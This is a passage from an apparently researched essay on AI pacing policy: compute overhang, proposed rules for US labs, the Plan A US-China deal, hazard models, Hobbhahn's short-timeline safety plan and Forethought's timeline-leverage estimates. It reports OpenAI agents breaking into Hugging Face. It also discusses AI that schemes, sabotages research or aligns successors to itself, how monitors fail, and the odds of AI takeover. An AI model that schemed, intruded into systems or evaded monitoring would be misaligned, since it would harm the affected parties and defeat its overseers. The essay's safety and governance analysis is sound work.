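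Hurrying also causes people to build more chips. In *Import AI 467*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Anthropic co-founder Clark reports Dwarkesh Patel's estimate that a chip able to run a human-level software engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the current price. Profits like that would pay for many new factories. A company that tries to use up the overhang by building better AI may therefore increase the supply of chips.

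Still, there is less idle hardware than there might have been. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a review of the second quarter of 2026, compares AI with the World Wide Web, which spread quickly because many people already had computers and modems. It argues that AI has moved from a compute overhang to a compute shortage.

That is partly what OpenAI hoped for, but a shortage of chips does not rule out a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Companies could move chips from serving customers to research, though a company that already used half its computing power for research could only double its research computing this way. A method that made every chip a hundred times more productive would have a much larger effect, even if every chip were already in use. Building AI early does little to prevent this kind of software-only explosion, which Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about.

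### How OpenAI's position changed

The number of leading American companies has stayed small, as OpenAI hoped, but they have raced anyway. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma because every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but none wants to slow down alone. Chinese developers are also close behind. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months.

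Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Learning during takeoff is supposed to work this way, through incidents that are serious but recoverable. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". OpenAI had learned more about the danger from experience, but had not yet learned how to remove it.

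Altman told reporters in July that he had talked to White House officials about the need for pacing. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that decisions about the pace of AI should be made democratically and not by any one lab.

This is less of a reversal than it seems, because Altman and two other OpenAI leaders had already suggested in a 2023 post, *Governance of superintelligence*, that developers could agree to limit how much frontier AI improved each year. Starting early and slowing down later can be parts of one strategy. But the early start is useful only if the slowdown happens, and OpenAI cannot guarantee that by itself.

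### The July 2026 statement

More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked for help with this problem in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They published it on 28 July, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. OpenAI helped shape the wording.

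The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control it. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing AI progress. They did not call for an immediate slowdown, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Someone who thought a slowdown was unnecessary in 2026 could sign because one might be necessary in 2027.

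Some people wanted the companies to begin without waiting for the federal government. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said in a comment on the statement that he would like the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately.

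The companies have since agreed on some safety measures, but not on how fast to develop AI. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development.

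### Four rules for American companies

On 5 August 2026, a week after the statement, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out rules the US government could impose. The project suggests starting with the simplest rules and moving to more difficult ones as the government gets better at enforcing them. It recommends either compute minimums or a limit on research models, but not both.

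| Rule | What a company would have to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Temporary pause** | Use all its computing power to serve customers | It is only a stopgap, and companies could prepare training data for later |
| **Compute minimums** | Spend, for example, 70% of its computing power on customers and 25% on published safety research | Most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak |
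| **Limit on research models** | Do AI research only with AI that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| **Risk limit** | Keep its estimated risk of causing an existential catastrophe below, for example, 1% a month | Assessors have to estimate the risk accurately and resist pressure from companies |

Compute minimums would leave a company only 5% of its computing power for making AI more capable. The obvious way to cheat is to label capability research as safety research, and the two are hard to tell apart. The project therefore wants companies to publish the results of their required safety work and most of the code. A company that used the computing power meant for safety to improve its models would then bear the whole cost but share the benefits with its competitors.

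But companies might then leave their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The project suggests starting with a minimum of about 5% and raising it if the rule produces safety research without much capability research.

Limiting research models has the most effect when takeoff is fast, because models then improve a lot in nine months. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research should expect to lose little by following the rule. The rule would also delay when AI could sabotage research or align the next model to itself instead of to people.

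The project likes the risk limit best, at least if a government can enforce it well. Under it, companies could move quickly when they had good evidence of safety, and would have a reason to use safer designs even if those were less efficient. In the project's example, full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which the risk limit reduces to about 40%.

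A monthly limit on risk allows more total risk the longer takeoff lasts. If the limit is 1% per company and three companies each reach it every month for 18 months, the combined risk is about 42%. If slowing down stretches takeoff to 30 months, the combined risk rises to about 60%. To prevent this increase, a regulator would have to lower the monthly limit as takeoff got longer, or set a limit on the total.

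Even 40% is an extremely high risk to permit. The project points out that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It accepts the 40% risk because it doubts that the United States, acting alone, could get the risk much lower and still stay ahead of China.

### Plan A: a deal with China

An international agreement could provide much more time. The project had published its proposal for one on 9 July in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the world follows the project's preferred strategy, "Plan A". In their announcement, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

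The plan has these main steps, as described in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* and Gan's work:

1. In 2029, the United States and China agree not to race. They declare their computing power and temporarily stop training new models, while inspectors check that data centres are only running existing ones.
2. Training resumes under what the project calls total research transparency. Companies publish their research but not their model weights, so each country can see what the others are doing and object to dangerous methods.
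3. Each country builds its new data centres where its rival could quickly put them out of action. American ones go in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.
4. In 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, development pauses again. It restarts in 2040, after AI has helped people with alignment research and government.

Thomas Larsen, a co-author, described the aim as spreading development over about a decade instead of one year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Life would still change very quickly during this "slowdown". World output might double every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo.

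Others would prefer to stop developing more advanced AI for now. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would restrict large training runs and dangerous research until development could continue without catastrophic risk. People could keep using current AI. The authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

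The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a long pause but thinks it would plausibly collapse within about a decade. The START treaties on nuclear weapons collapsed after thirty years, and a longer pause gives a secret project more time to succeed. If the race is going to resume anyway, it may be safer to make some careful progress while the agreement holds.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether an agreement would last and whether more capable AI would help with safety. Someone should prefer to stop if they expect the agreement to last and think more capable AI would mainly add danger, but should prefer Plan A if they expect the agreement to break down and think more capable AI could do useful alignment research before then.

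### What a slowdown could achieve

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled rules like these. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a company divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, it puts half into capability research and 5% into safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months, and takeoff from an Automated Coder to TED-AI takes 18 months.

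Gan measures danger by the hazard, which is the chance each month of permanently losing control of AI, given that this hasn't happened yet:

monthly hazard = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger from using AI at its current level for a month, *v* is how fast AI is improving, and *k* is the danger from each unit of improvement. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. As *S* grows, both kinds of danger fall by the same proportion. A pause sets *v* to zero but leaves *h*, so some danger remains while safety researchers work.

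Gan assumes that *h* and *k* rise with capability. In his numerical example, the first half of the improvement in capability takes about 15 months and the second half takes only three. Three-quarters of the danger falls in those last three months. Safety knowledge gained before then is especially valuable.

At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. This corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−1.39), or about 25%. If a company pauses at the start of takeoff and does a year of safety research at the usual rate, Gan's numbers imply that the hazard at every later stage is 64% lower. The table shows how much the results depend on this figure, but leaves out the danger during the pause.

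| How much the extra year lowers later hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 75% |
| By a quarter | 65% |
| By half | 50% |
| By 64%, as Gan assumes | 39% |
| By 90% | 13% |

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms. Gan chose his figure so that a one-year pause would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, matching the AI Futures Project's example. The model therefore shows what follows from the project's guesses but is not independent evidence for them. If safety research achieved nothing, a pause would slightly increase the risk, because people would be exposed to existing AI for another year.

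Gan uses the model to ask whether a government can promise both a low monthly risk and a short delay. In his example, without any safety knowledge, the final AI would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Reducing the hazard that much would take at least 17 months if the company used all its computing power for safety research. A one-year delay gives the company 30 months in total, so the government can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. It must be somewhat more productive than that, because the company also has to develop the AI.

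One strategy that comes close to this minimum is to do safety research first and then develop AI at the original speed. After a year of waiting, the company has four times as much computing power. It can then follow the full-speed schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity at which this works, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%.

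Gan's paper on racing companies shows why they might not slow down voluntarily. A company that speeds up has a better chance of winning the market but bears only part of the danger it creates. In the paper's three-company case, takeoff lasts 18 months if the companies race. If all three followed the rule that was best for them jointly, it would last 69 months, and the risk would fall from 75% to about 4%. One company slowing down alone achieves much less. Requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, with no limit on speed, reduces the risk only to 54%.

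In the same model, companies also slow to the 69-month pace if they publish all their capability research immediately, because then nobody can get ahead. This result supports the transparency in Plan A, but it assumes that no rival outside the agreement reads the research.

### Would an agreement hold?

The overhang argument that OpenAI once used against waiting is also one of the best arguments against Plan A. The plan would pause most software progress around 2030 but let computing power keep growing. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.

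If the agreement broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks. In 2040 it could take less than a day. Many more projects would also be able to start an explosion, and cheaters could immediately use any powerful methods that the agreement had banned.

How bad this is depends on what would have happened otherwise. If an intelligence explosion was already almost certain to kill everyone, making it faster changes little, but if a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could create a new danger.

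The project proposes destroying the data centres if anyone breaks the agreement. Davidson doubts that governments could detect cheating and respond within days, or that they would choose to. If the United States cheated, China could let its own data centres be destroyed along with America's, or keep them and join the race. Stopping the United States from rebuilding would also mean destroying chip factories and robots in both countries, which by then would make up much of the physical economy.

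Davidson leans towards limiting hardware first and letting software improve slowly, because governments could allow more chips later if this went badly, but would find it very hard to destroy chips they already had. But limiting chips could push developers towards smaller, more efficient models that think in a form people can't read, which are probably less safe than large models whose reasoning people can read. He is unsure which approach is safer, and is sympathetic to Plan A overall.

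In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) finds a similar problem. During a pause, the country that is behind keeps gaining computing power, so it could catch up faster if it cheated. In his example, after two years of the pause it would need less than six months to catch up, down from 12 at the start. The other country then has less time to respond, and both have to pay for closer monitoring. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

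In this example, voluntary cooperation lasts about 19 months. It lasts about 25 months if both countries do verified safety research, and 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, there is no agreement. All of these periods are shorter than the five years intended for the second pause in Plan A, but they depend on what Gan assumes the agreement is worth to each country.

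In Gan's papers, extra computing power lets a company that has paused do more safety research, but it also makes it easier for a country to cheat on an agreement. The first effect would matter more within one well-regulated country, and the second between two countries that distrust each other.

Verification is easier inside one country. The AI Futures Project thinks that for American companies, it would be enough to have auditors with the same access as employees, protection for whistleblowers, and harsh penalties. It believes the government could start pacing almost immediately. An agreement with China would need stronger checks, such as devices that monitor traffic inside data centres, and a way to find undeclared chips.

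### Rivals and stolen models

If American companies alone slow down, China might overtake them. The AI Futures Project replies that China would take about a year to catch up even if American development stopped completely. Much of China's progress comes from copying the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, so China would slow down too. If China came close to taking the lead, the United States could speed up again.

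A year is useful, but far less than the four extra years in Gan's model of companies following a common rule. The United States could also misjudge how close China was. The project's estimate that China would need a year is a judgment, and Gan builds it into his model, so his results can't confirm it.

The two also disagree about when to slow down. The project wants most of the extra time late in takeoff, when AI is most dangerous but can also do the most useful safety research. Gan finds that this can increase the danger for the whole world if China keeps racing, because China can then catch up when both countries have very powerful AI. Compute minimums spread the delay more evenly and avoid this problem in his example. A rule that works best for one country alone may therefore be a bad choice when that country has a determined rival.

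The risk of theft led Christiano to propose his pause, and it also weakens the case for racing. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

Plan A raises a different worry, because it would help China catch up openly. Davidson says that under the plan, the United States' share of the world's AI computing power falls from about 80% to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. China would also have access to the same published algorithms. If the agreement then collapsed, China would be in a much better position to win a race than it is today. Davidson still thinks the plan reduces the risk of AI takeover overall.

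### The cost of delay

Delaying AI also delays its benefits, such as new medicines and cheaper goods. In Gan's model, the strategy that reduces the risk to 8% deprives customers of 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including everything from the first two years. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, a company could keep both promises by spending seven and a half months on safety first, and customers would lose only about 4% over five years.

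Compute minimums would be easier on customers at first. Gan assumes that companies spend 45% of their computing power serving customers today, and the AI Futures Project's example would raise that share to at least 70%. Customers would get more use out of existing models but wait longer for better ones.

Some critics doubt that there is much danger of a fast takeoff. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, accept that there is evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but question how much automation will speed up AI. If they are right, strict pacing could give up real benefits to prevent a fast takeoff that would not have happened anyway. That is a good reason to begin with rules that sacrifice little if takeoff turns out to be slow, such as the limit on research models.

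Slowing AI development early adds more time before AI can automate coding than after. In 2023, OpenAI wanted the opposite trade, with less time before that point and more after it. But governments that wait to slow development may miss their chance, because they could change their minds or fail to agree that AI had reached the dangerous stage. Starting early also gives regulators practice.

In August, the AI Futures Project was confident that strict pacing should begin by the time companies have an Automated Coder. Its members disagreed about whether to start it immediately, partly because their median dates for an Automated Coder ranged from 2027 to 2030. They all supported trying milder rules right away, such as making companies spend 5–20% of their computing power on published safety research. Their November forecast implies that companies will probably have an Automated Coder by the end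 of 2027, so by the group's own standard, governments have at most about a year to get strict pacing ready.

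## Choosing work under a deadline: Hobbhahn's plan and Forethought's estimate of leverage

Few people working on AI safety can set the pace of AI development, but all of them have to choose what to work on. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, a five-year project will finish too late. If that doesn't happen until 2045, people who spent the next two years on emergencies will have missed a chance to train the researchers and build the institutions needed by then.

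### A plan for a company that won't wait

In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, complained that there was no sufficiently detailed public plan for AGI arriving by 2027. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025), he imagines a company that expects to build AGI by then and will follow his advice as long as doing so delays it by no more than three months.

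Hobbhahn's median forecast was that AI would reliably do eight-hour machine-learning tasks in 2026 and replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027. By 2028, AI companies would have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers. He thought the chance of this was above 10%, high enough that somebody should have a plan for it.

Hobbhahn's other assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. He assumes no major breakthroughs in alignment, so people have to rely on better versions of the tools they had in 2025. He also assumes that there are no big treaties or laws, that nobody is willing to stop racing, and that AI systems keep roughly the same design but may stop reasoning in a form that people can read.

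Under these conditions, he thinks a company has to do at least two things. First, it has to protect its model weights, because safety work on a model does little good if a thief is running a copy without the safeguards. Second, it has to ensure that the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research isn't successfully scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate. The company could then use that AI to do a hundred years of safety research in less than a year, and use the results to make the next AI safe.

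So the plan only requires that by 2027 people can trust an AI to help them solve alignment, not that they have already solved it.

Hobbhahn divides the work into two layers. The first contains what he considers essential:

- Keep AI systems reasoning in words that people can read and that reflect the real causes of their actions. He would accept this even if it doubled the cost of ordinary uses and made high-stakes ones five times as expensive.
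- Monitor what the systems think and do, especially when they work inside AI companies.
- Develop methods of control, which are meant to prevent serious harm even if a model is scheming.
- Find out when and why models scheme, and decide in advance what to do if one is caught.
- Build better tests of what models can do and what they tend to do.
- Protect weights and research secrets from thieves, from staff and from the models themselves.

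Monitoring is the main defence and control is the backup if people can still read a model's reasoning; otherwise, control is the main defence and monitoring is the backup. Hobbhahn wrote that a plan without this layer would very likely end in catastrophe. After a reader objected, he softened this, saying that such a plan would carry more risk than humanity should accept.

The second layer includes better training methods and more basic research, such as interpretability, the attempt to work out what is happening inside a model. Hobbhahn also asked companies to explain their safety plans openly and build a strong safety culture. He thought only militaries, if anyone, had the kind of culture he wanted.

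He puts basic research in the second layer because of the deadline. Such research might eventually provide much stronger evidence that a model is safe, but he considers it too risky to rely on within two or three years, whereas monitoring mostly needs patient engineering. He suggests that some researchers might stop running experiments and write a hundred project proposals for AI systems to carry out later, though he has not thought this through in detail.

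Hobbhahn admits that his safeguards may provide less protection in combination than they seem to. If two monitors each miss one in ten dangerous actions and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only one in a hundred. But the second monitor adds nothing if it misses the same actions as the first. He wanted experiments to show which safeguards fail together. He also admits that a company unwilling to wait more than three months might not pay extra for readable reasoning either.

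### The missing government

A commenter on the post pointed out that it omits work that could make the US government more likely to step in, or to do something useful if it did. A plan built around government would include demonstrating dangerous abilities to officials and deciding what the other companies should do if one pulls far ahead. It would also include preparing proposals for an international project or a way to verify a treaty, so that a government that suddenly became worried had something to adopt.

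The commenter accepted that governments might not react in time, but thought nobody should be confident that they wouldn't. American interest in AI rose sharply after ChatGPT, and Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the September 11 attacks.

Hobbhahn's assumption is reasonable for working out what a company should do if it gets no help, but it is a poor guide to how everyone in the field should divide their effort. If a company will accept a delay of only three months, a longer one may have to come from government.

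### What has been done since 2025

Hobbhahn's forecast has held up better than his safeguards. AI is probably somewhat less reliable than he expected it to be by now, judging by how often OpenAI's agents still fail at half-day research tasks. But the AI Futures Project now expects AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027, the year he chose.

Security is far below the level Hobbhahn called for, which was at least the fourth of five. Even that level would probably not stop a major government that made theft a top priority. Christiano's account of recent break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that much weaker attackers can succeed. Monitoring has not been good enough either, as OpenAI learned from the attack on Hugging Face.

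Outside testing has improved more, because METR was able to investigate Anthropic from the inside. There are also more plans. Hobbhahn had suggested a prize for the best one, and a contest for better AGI safety plans began in July 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* is far more detailed than his post, and it drops his assumption that nobody will stop racing. In *Plan A*'s list of further research, Larsen (2026) argues that competing proposals also need to be worked through as scenarios. He says no other public plan has been worked through this way in nearly as much depth, which makes hidden contradictions in those plans hard to find.

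### Two ways to improve the future

Many people who share Hobbhahn's concern about 2027 go further and argue that work aimed at short timelines has the most leverage, meaning that the same effort improves the long-term future most if AI arrives soon. Their reasons are that few people are prepared for that case and that an AI takeover is more likely in it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, accepts both points but argues that they leave out much of what determines leverage.

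Taylor and MacAskill separate two ways of doing good. Takeover impact comes from making an AI takeover less likely:

takeover impact = (cut in the probability of takeover) × (value of a future without takeover)

Trajectory impact comes from making a future without a takeover better, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power:

trajectory impact = (increase in the value of a future without takeover) × (probability of avoiding takeover)

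The usual argument for short timelines considers only how much people can cut the risk. But preventing a takeover is worth less if the world is then likely to end up as a dictatorship. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | AI arrives early | AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in takeover risk | 2 points | 1 point |
| Value of a future without takeover | 40 | 80 |
| Takeover impact | 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 | 0.01 × 80 = 0.8 |
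| Probability of this arrival date | 25% | 75% |
| Expected impact | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The same effort cuts the risk twice as much if AI arrives early rather than late, but the future it saves is worth half as much. Leverage is therefore equal in the two cases, and each deserves weight in proportion to its probability. The late case is three times as likely, so it deserves three times as much weight.

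Trajectory impact depends on the chance of avoiding a takeover. Raising the value of the future by 5 is worth 2.5 if that chance is 50%, and 4 if it is 80%.

### 2027, 2035 or 2045

Forethought compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research:

| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who leads** | Very likely one of today's leading American companies | Probably the United States, but quite possibly China | The United States and China are about equally likely |
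| **Takeoff** | Fast and driven mostly by software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
| **The world by then** | Much like today, with no binding agreements on transformative AI | Used to AI at or above today's level | AI is a deep part of the economy and society |
| **The safety field** | Rich, but without time to spend most of its money | Larger, with better opportunities to spend money | Twenty more years of learning and growth |

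Neglectedness favours work on 2027, as it does work on a fast takeoff, because fewer other people will have had time to help. By 2045 many others may have taken up the problem, and perhaps solved it without help from today's AI safety community. The total risk is also probably lower in that case, which limits how much anyone can reduce it.

Growth in resources favours the later dates. Forethought says the effective altruism movement has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027, and between about six and 55 times as large in 2045. Later arrival also gives people more time to start organisations and train researchers who can use the money.

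More time doesn't guarantee more money, though. AI might arrive late because investment in it has collapsed, and many people who fund safety work have much of their wealth in AI. In October, Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent reported a 10% estimate from Claude and said their own guess would have been higher. Such a crash would reduce resources in the situation where Forethought expects to have more.

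Understanding of the risks also improves with time. Researchers have studied some important dangers, including AI-enabled coups, in depth for only a few years. Another eight or eighteen years of research might uncover much better ways to prevent these dangers and AI takeover.

An early takeover might be less likely than it seems, because developers train today's AI on human writing, which gives it detailed knowledge of human values. AI that arrives later may have a different design that lacks this advantage. Taylor and MacAskill still think more time probably lowers the overall risk.

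### How good is a future without a takeover?

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chance of a nearly ideal future if there is no AI takeover. They treated this chance as a rough measure of the future's value. A good outcome has to get past several obstacles, so they multiplied the chances of getting past each one. These are Taylor's estimates:

| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
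| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Giving power to enough people with good values | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| Avoiding failures to think values through or to reach compromises | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| **All four** | **21%** | **27%** | **16%** |

The published figure for 2045 is 14%, but Taylor's four estimates multiply to about 16%. The middle date comes out best either way.

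It does so because the main threat to a free society changes over time. If AI arrives in 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining decisive power over every other country, and a 22% risk of a coup if it gains that power. Together, these add about 19 percentage points to the risk of rule by a tiny group. China adds only 5 points, from a 10% chance of gaining such power and a 50% chance that a tiny group would then rule.

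By 2045, she expects the American coup risk to be only 7%, because takeoff is slower and people are better prepared. But she expects China's chance of dominance to have risen to 50%, and its contribution to the combined risk to have risen to about 25 percentage points. She estimates that the combined risk is lower in 2035 than at either end of the range of dates.

MacAskill is much more pessimistic, mainly because he thinks people with good enough values would be unlikely to have power. His overall figures are 4.4% for 2027, 6.8% for 2035 and 4.3% for 2045, but his ranking is similar. He values a future without a takeover 54% more in 2035 than in 2027, compared with Taylor's 29%.

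Someone choosing between the two dates therefore needs to cut the risk of takeover by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times as much for 2027 as for the other date for the work to have equal leverage. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policy workers who can start now probably exceed that ratio, and so should focus on short timelines.

Forethought recommends that funders, by contrast, focus on dates closer to 2035, partly because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. New organisations need time to hire and train people. If takeoff is slower, funders might also be able to pay for large amounts of human-level AI labour while people can still control it. Forethought tentatively suggests 2045 for people who work on trajectory impact, because they benefit from the higher chance of avoiding a takeover.

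That last recommendation is weaker. The safety community has close ties to today's leading AI companies, so it has a good chance of getting them to take unusual concerns seriously, such as whether AI systems can be sentient. It might have much less influence over a government project or a Chinese company in 2045.

The worse people expect a future without a takeover to be, the more reason they have to work on improving it rather than on reducing takeover risk, provided that improving it is not much harder. Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 50%. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point then adds 0.21 points to the chance of a nearly ideal future on Taylor's 2027 figures, but only 0.044 points on MacAskill's more pessimistic ones. Raising the value of a future without a takeover by one point adds 0.5 points on either set of figures.

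These estimates are very rough. Taylor and MacAskill had expected the future to look better with longer timelines, and they say they could have put 2027 first if they had made the estimates on another day. The estimates also depend on values, and someone who ranked futures by how much suffering they contain would have to estimate something quite different. The more reliable point is that a reduction in risk has to be multiplied by the value of what survives.

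### How long different kinds of work take to pay off

Delaney, in *What timelines to act on* (2026), applies the question of leverage to particular strategies:

| Work | When it can matter |
|---|---|
| Policy and governance inside AI companies | Even if AI arrives very soon |
| US government policy | On almost any timeline |
| Policy in China and in middle powers | Mostly on medium and longer timelines |
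| Building careers and training new researchers | Mostly on medium and longer timelines |

An AI company can change its own rules in days if its leaders agree. A national law takes longer, but the United States is likely to matter whenever AI arrives, because it has most of today's leading companies. Middle powers, which have some influence but no leading role in AI, are unlikely to affect what an American company does next year. China already has more influence than they do, but outsiders would need years to help build a strong safety community there, and China is also more likely to lead by then.

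Delaney adds that the dates people should plan for depend on how pessimistic they are overall. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives early, with a 30% risk of catastrophe, and an 80% chance that it arrives late, with a 2.5% risk. The total risk is 8%, and three-quarters of it comes from early arrival. An optimist who wants to prevent extinction should therefore concentrate on short timelines. A strong pessimist may think that early arrival is almost certainly fatal whatever anyone does, and so may achieve more by preparing for longer timelines, where success is possible.

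He finds the reasons to focus on short timelines slightly stronger. He suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's own forecast, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. But he thinks people should plan for different dates even if they agree on the forecast. People who already work at AI companies or in key government jobs should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones.

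*Timelines to what?* (2026) works through one such choice, whether someone should spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make the person 40% more effective each year from 2029 to 2036 and make no difference after that. If we assume a single date for transformative AI, the end of 2033, the two choices are equal, because five years of work at 1.4 times the usual effectiveness are worth the same as seven ordinary years.

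The post argues that the arrival of AI is the wrong deadline, because people will make some of the most important decisions before it and others after it. It uses Greenblatt's estimate of how those decisions will be spread over time, and assumes that, compared with work from 2029 to 2036, work before 2029 has three times as much leverage and work after 2036 has a third as much.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Share after allowing for leverage |
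|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% |

Before the adjustment, the student gives up 15 points to gain 18 (40% of 45), so the degree is worthwhile. After it, the student gives up 44 points to gain about 17. The result depends heavily on the assumed multipliers, which come from a survey on a slightly different question, but it shows that leverage can reverse a decision even when the forecast stays the same.

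### Work that can't wait for a clearer forecast

People could avoid choosing between short and long timelines by doing the urgent work now and turning to slower projects later if AI still hasn't arrived. Greenblatt argues, in reply to Ord's *Broad Timelines*, that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at long timelines is less often useful if AI comes soon. For example, a team that learns to monitor today's models can apply much of what it learned to different models in 2035.

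This works only if the slower projects can be hurried, and some can't. A field that grows by 25% a year, with each group of researchers training the next, will be about half as large on any later date if it starts three years late. Money can't easily make up the difference, because there won't be enough experienced people to teach the newcomers.

Other work has to happen in a fixed order. A politician usually wins a state or junior national office before a more powerful one, so supporters who wait until 2034 will be too late to help someone reach high office by 2035. Some international agreements may also need a long series of steps, including technical ones. In their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox report that he wants hardware specialists to start building devices for verifying what data centres are doing. Governments that suddenly decide to make a deal will need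 devices that already work.

Security has a similar problem, even on short timelines. Hobbhahn expected that companies would need protections when they automated their research, and that some of these would take several years to develop. Those might not seem necessary at the start, but companies could not add them at the last minute.

Even aligned superintelligence might come too late to help with some problems. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask which coming challenges people can leave to it. They point to challenges that arise early and opportunities that close early. For example, if a small group has already used AI to seize power, it may not want a better-informed AI adviser to undo the takeover.

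Ord gives a way to estimate how much expected value a slow project loses because transformative AI might arrive first. He thought a book would take about five years to have much effect, and in March 2026 he gave transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner, so the book kept 80% of its expected value. If a slow project has a chance *p* of coming too late, its value when it comes in time must be more than 1/(1 − *p*) times that of a quick alternative for it to be the better choice. When *p* is 20%, this threshold is 1.25 times. The extra leverage of early work raises the threshold, but Ord still guessed that someone whose best option took five to ten years to have an effect should stick with it about half the time.

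### How the November forecasts change the weights

If the chance of being too late is 80%, the book would instead have to be five times as good as the alternative by Ord's calculation. He made his own estimate of that chance before METR's report on Anthropic, and he could reasonably give a higher figure now without fully accepting the AI Futures Project's forecast.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect on Forethought's scenarios. Suppose a researcher could cut takeover risk by 1.5 points if AI research is automated by the end of 2027, 1 point in the 2035 case and 0.5 points in the 2045 case. Multiplying these by Taylor's values gives leverages of 0.315, 0.27 and 0.08. The table shows how the researcher's expected impact would divide among the scenarios under two forecasts.

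| Scenario | Probability under an older forecast | Share of expected impact | Probability under a newer forecast | Share of expected impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 28% | 50% | 58% |
| 2035 | 50% | 61% | 40% | 39% |
| 2045 | 30% | 11% | 10% | 3% |

The new forecast makes AI arriving in 2027 the most important case, but two-fifths of the expected impact still comes from AI arriving later. It makes sense for one person to concentrate on whichever case suits their skills, but moving the whole field to the 2027 case would be a mistake, because the hundredth person lobbying the same company is likely to add less than the first.

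Delaney's rule now gives very different dates depending on the forecaster. For the AI Futures Project's forecasters, the 30th percentile is no later than 2027. Ord's 20% chance by early 2031 and median of 2038 imply a 30th percentile of around 2033. The rule is useful only to someone who has already decided how much to trust each forecast.

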